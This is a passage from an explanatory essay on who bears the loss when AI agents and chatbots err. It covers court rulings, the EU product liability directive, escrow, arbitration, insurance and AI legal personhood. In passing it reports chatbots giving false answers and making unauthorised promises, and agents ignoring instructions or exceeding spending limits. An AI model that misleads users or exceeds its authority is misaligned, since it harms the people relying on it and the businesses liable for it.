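If Lisa has to pay the hotel, she can try to recover the money from the operator. Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot told Moffatt, which the tribunal read as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal called this argument remarkable and rejected it. It said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

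The decision doesn't guarantee that Lisa would win. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the decision isn't binding in the United States and came from a straightforward case of misleading a consumer. Lisa's operator probably has a clear disclaimer, and the tribunal didn't decide whether one would have protected Air Canada, because the airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

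Later rulings differ on how much a warning helps. On June 9, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the cited sources did not contain these claims, which the court called "the defendant's own statements". Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this argument. Google will challenge the judgment and says the case concerns isolated errors (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026).

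The Hangzhou Internet Court in China had reached a different result in December 2025. A chatbot gave a man false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because the chatbot was neither a legal person nor the company's agent, and users couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise. The court also found that the company wasn't at fault, because it had displayed prominent warnings and taken the industry's usual precautions.

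The facts of the cases explain some of this difference. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and lost money, while the man in Hangzhou asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and couldn't show a loss. The Munich publishers weren't relying on Google's summaries, so a warning to users didn't protect them. A shop harmed by someone else's agent is in a similar position, because it never agreed to the operator's disclaimer.

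Lisa may have no contract with the developer. But in July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let job applicants continue discrimination claims against the company that supplied employers with AI screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't find the company liable. If Lisa recovers her money from a small operator, the operator's contract with the developer may determine whether it can pass the cost on to the developer.

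Small changes to the facts could shift the loss to someone else.

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Lisa saw the Florida address and approved the booking | Lisa |
| The agent ignored her instruction to book in Italy | The operator, unless its terms validly exclude this |
| The agent exceeded a spending limit that the hotel could see | The hotel |
| The hotel's own chatbot promised a refund that it doesn't offer | The hotel |
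| A thief used Lisa's card through an agent | Her bank or the hotel, depending on the card rules |

### Software as a product in European law

In all these disputes, Lisa may have to show that somebody broke a promise or was careless. Under product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this rule to software. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026.

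The EU directive applies to cloud software and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Hangzhou court had refused to treat a provider this way, reasoning that generative AI is a service because it has no stable quality that anyone could inspect. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and it doesn't count mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. A court may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

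The directive wouldn't help Lisa recover the $600 she spent on the wrong hotel room. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. She might have a claim if the agent had deleted her family photographs. Because only individuals can claim, the directive wouldn't help a cheated business either.

For the harms it does cover, the directive removes several obstacles that strangers face:

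- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
- The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, such as a model, can each be liable for the whole loss. Neither can use a contract to avoid paying the victim.
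- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or representative there. If she can't find anyone responsible, she can ask the seller, which becomes liable itself if it doesn't name someone within a month.
- The directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, so smaller losses count too.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates, which matters for products that change as often as GPT-4o did. But they have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may use this defence often, since even they can't fully explain how their models work, but it shouldn't cover a fault that ordinary testing would have revealed.

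Victims may still have to wait for their own country to act, because a directive takes effect through national laws. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed one, and ten other countries had published drafts (Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). Ireland had promised to meet the December deadline but hadn't published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026), so each country's contract and negligence law still governs mistaken purchases. The UK's Law Commission is consulting until January 14, 2027, on whether the UK should also treat software and AI as products.

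### Escrow, chargebacks and arbitration

Lisa and the hotel can also agree in advance on ways to settle problems without a court, such as escrow. Suppose Lisa's agent hires an unknown translation agent for $600. An escrow service holds the money while the translation agent works, and releases it once Lisa accepts the document. This stops the translator from disappearing with the money and Lisa from taking the translation without paying. As with a stake, the translator has to do without the money in the meantime.

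Escrow works best when someone can check delivery quickly. Nobody would leave payment for tax advice in escrow for the years it might take to find a mistake. The escrow service also needs a way to settle disputes, because Lisa might reject a good translation.

In a chargeback, a customer who has already paid complains to her bank, which can reverse the charge and recover the money from the merchant. This suits cases in which a thief used the card or the goods never arrived. Lisa's complaint fits neither case, because she had authorised her agent to pay for a room and the hotel in Florida provided the one it booked. If banks reversed such charges, hotels would pay for other companies' faulty agents and have good reason to turn agents away.

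In arbitration, the parties choose a private judge and agree to accept the decision. This can be cheaper than going to court, and software may reduce the cost further. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now has an AI arbitrator that drafts decisions for a human arbitrator to review. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), it initially handles only two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, and both parties must opt in, so it can't yet help with a dispute over a $600 hotel room.

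Arbitration can also protect a careless company. American businesses often combine an arbitration clause with a ban on collective actions. If the travel firm did this, each of its 1,000 customers would have to claim separately, and most would give up.

An agent that makes hundreds of purchases needs a way to find such clauses before it agrees to them. On June 24, 2026, the AAA and the technology company Integra Ledger launched an open standard for this, the Legal Context Protocol. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes it as an addition to existing payment and identity systems. The protocol lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, the parties' consent, the law that applies and the procedure for disputes. Its backers include Google, IBM and Wayfair, and anyone with a web server can use it.

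With such a system, the hotel could publish its terms in a form that Lisa's agent can read. The agent could notice that the room was non-refundable and that disputes went to arbitration, check whether Lisa had allowed it to accept such terms, and, if not, ask her. A record of what it accepted would help both sides later. But terms that are easy to find can still be unfair, and the protocol can't check whether the agent chose the right city. The AAA also earns money from arbitration, so it gains if agents agree to more of it.

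### What insurers will cover

A stranger who wins a judgment against an operator with no money can't collect it from the operator, but insurance can cover it. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched a policy through the start-up Armilla that covers legal claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or another party (PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)). Because the product has to underperform, the insurer might not have to pay for any of a chatbot's wrong answers if it gives them 5% of the time, as expected.

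Ordinary business insurance may not cover the loss. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, supplies the wording, and each insurer decides whether to use it, so two firms running the same agent may have very different cover.

Insurers are wary partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500, so about $20 million is enough to cover the claims in almost any year.

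Now suppose all the firms use one model, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in it causes every firm to lose $1 million in the same year. The average total loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available to pay the claims. If keeping money available costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge each firm about $90,000, compared with $11,600 when losses are independent. Few firms would pay $90,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000.

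Real portfolios fall between these cases, since firms use different models and a fault rarely harms every user. An insurer can also limit how many of its customers rely on one model, or cap what it pays for a single fault. But if the cap were $50 million and the losses $1 billion, victims would receive five cents on the dollar. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of how quickly such losses can build up. Automated trading probably made the crash worse, and about $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes, although prices soon recovered most of the loss.

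Insurance can also make operators less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. An insurer can counter this by charging more to cover agents without safeguards. In the earlier example, the firm saves $8,000 by not showing customers a map, so a $10,000 discount for showing it would make the map worthwhile.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

Schneier wants the law to bind the people behind AI systems. In a 2026 essay, he and Sanders argue that a company should be just as liable for its AI as for an employee who wrote the same summary or signed the same contract. Otherwise, it could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. They accept that this may make some products, such as AI lawyers and doctors, too expensive to run, but they see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that nobody can trust.

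Hadfield and Koh consider a similar rule, under which every agent that makes contracts would have a registered person or company accountable for everything it does. They point out that the law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will do so and no reliable way to restrain it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer part of this objection well in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that a person only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that anyone who deploys one should expect this. A company could therefore be negligent for letting an agent act without limits, even if nobody could have predicted what it would do.

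They are more cautious about strict liability, which would make the company pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution. They think that without better systems for tracing and insuring losses, the risk would discourage companies from using agents at all. They propose such a system, so they have some interest in this conclusion. But the insurance example is a reason to take the concern seriously, at least for faults that affect many firms at once.

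Hadfield and Koh's alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. It could then sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. This could help victims who can't find the agent's owner. If every agent had to hold $50,000 before it could trade, a shop cheated out of $2,000 could claim from the agent's money without having to work out whether the user, the operator or the developer was to blame.

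Owners could use a legally separate agent to limit their own liability. Suppose a company worth $10 million sets up such an agent and gives it $5,000. If the agent causes a loss of $200,000, the victim gets at most $5,000. The owner also has little reason to be careful, because it would lose money by spending $8,000 on a precaution to avoid a $5,000 loss. If Air Canada's chatbot had really been a separate entity, Moffatt would have had a claim against a program with no money.

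Owners can already do something similar with an ordinary company. One commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, which concerns criminal liability, predicts that anyone deploying an AI would set up a company solely for that purpose. Legal personhood could make this cheaper and more common.

A law could require agents to hold enough money to cover serious losses, but like a large stake, this would tie up money and exclude small operators. The law could also make the owner pay whatever the agent's own funds didn't cover. Personhood would then no longer protect the owner from having to pay, but much of the need for it would also disappear, since compulsory insurance could provide the same fund, as it does for cars.

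Personhood would be most useful when the owner has vanished or gone bankrupt, but there are other ways to handle that case. The EU directive lets member states compensate victims through special schemes if the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without using public money. An industry fund of this kind could pay someone injured by an abandoned agent without giving the agent any legal rights.
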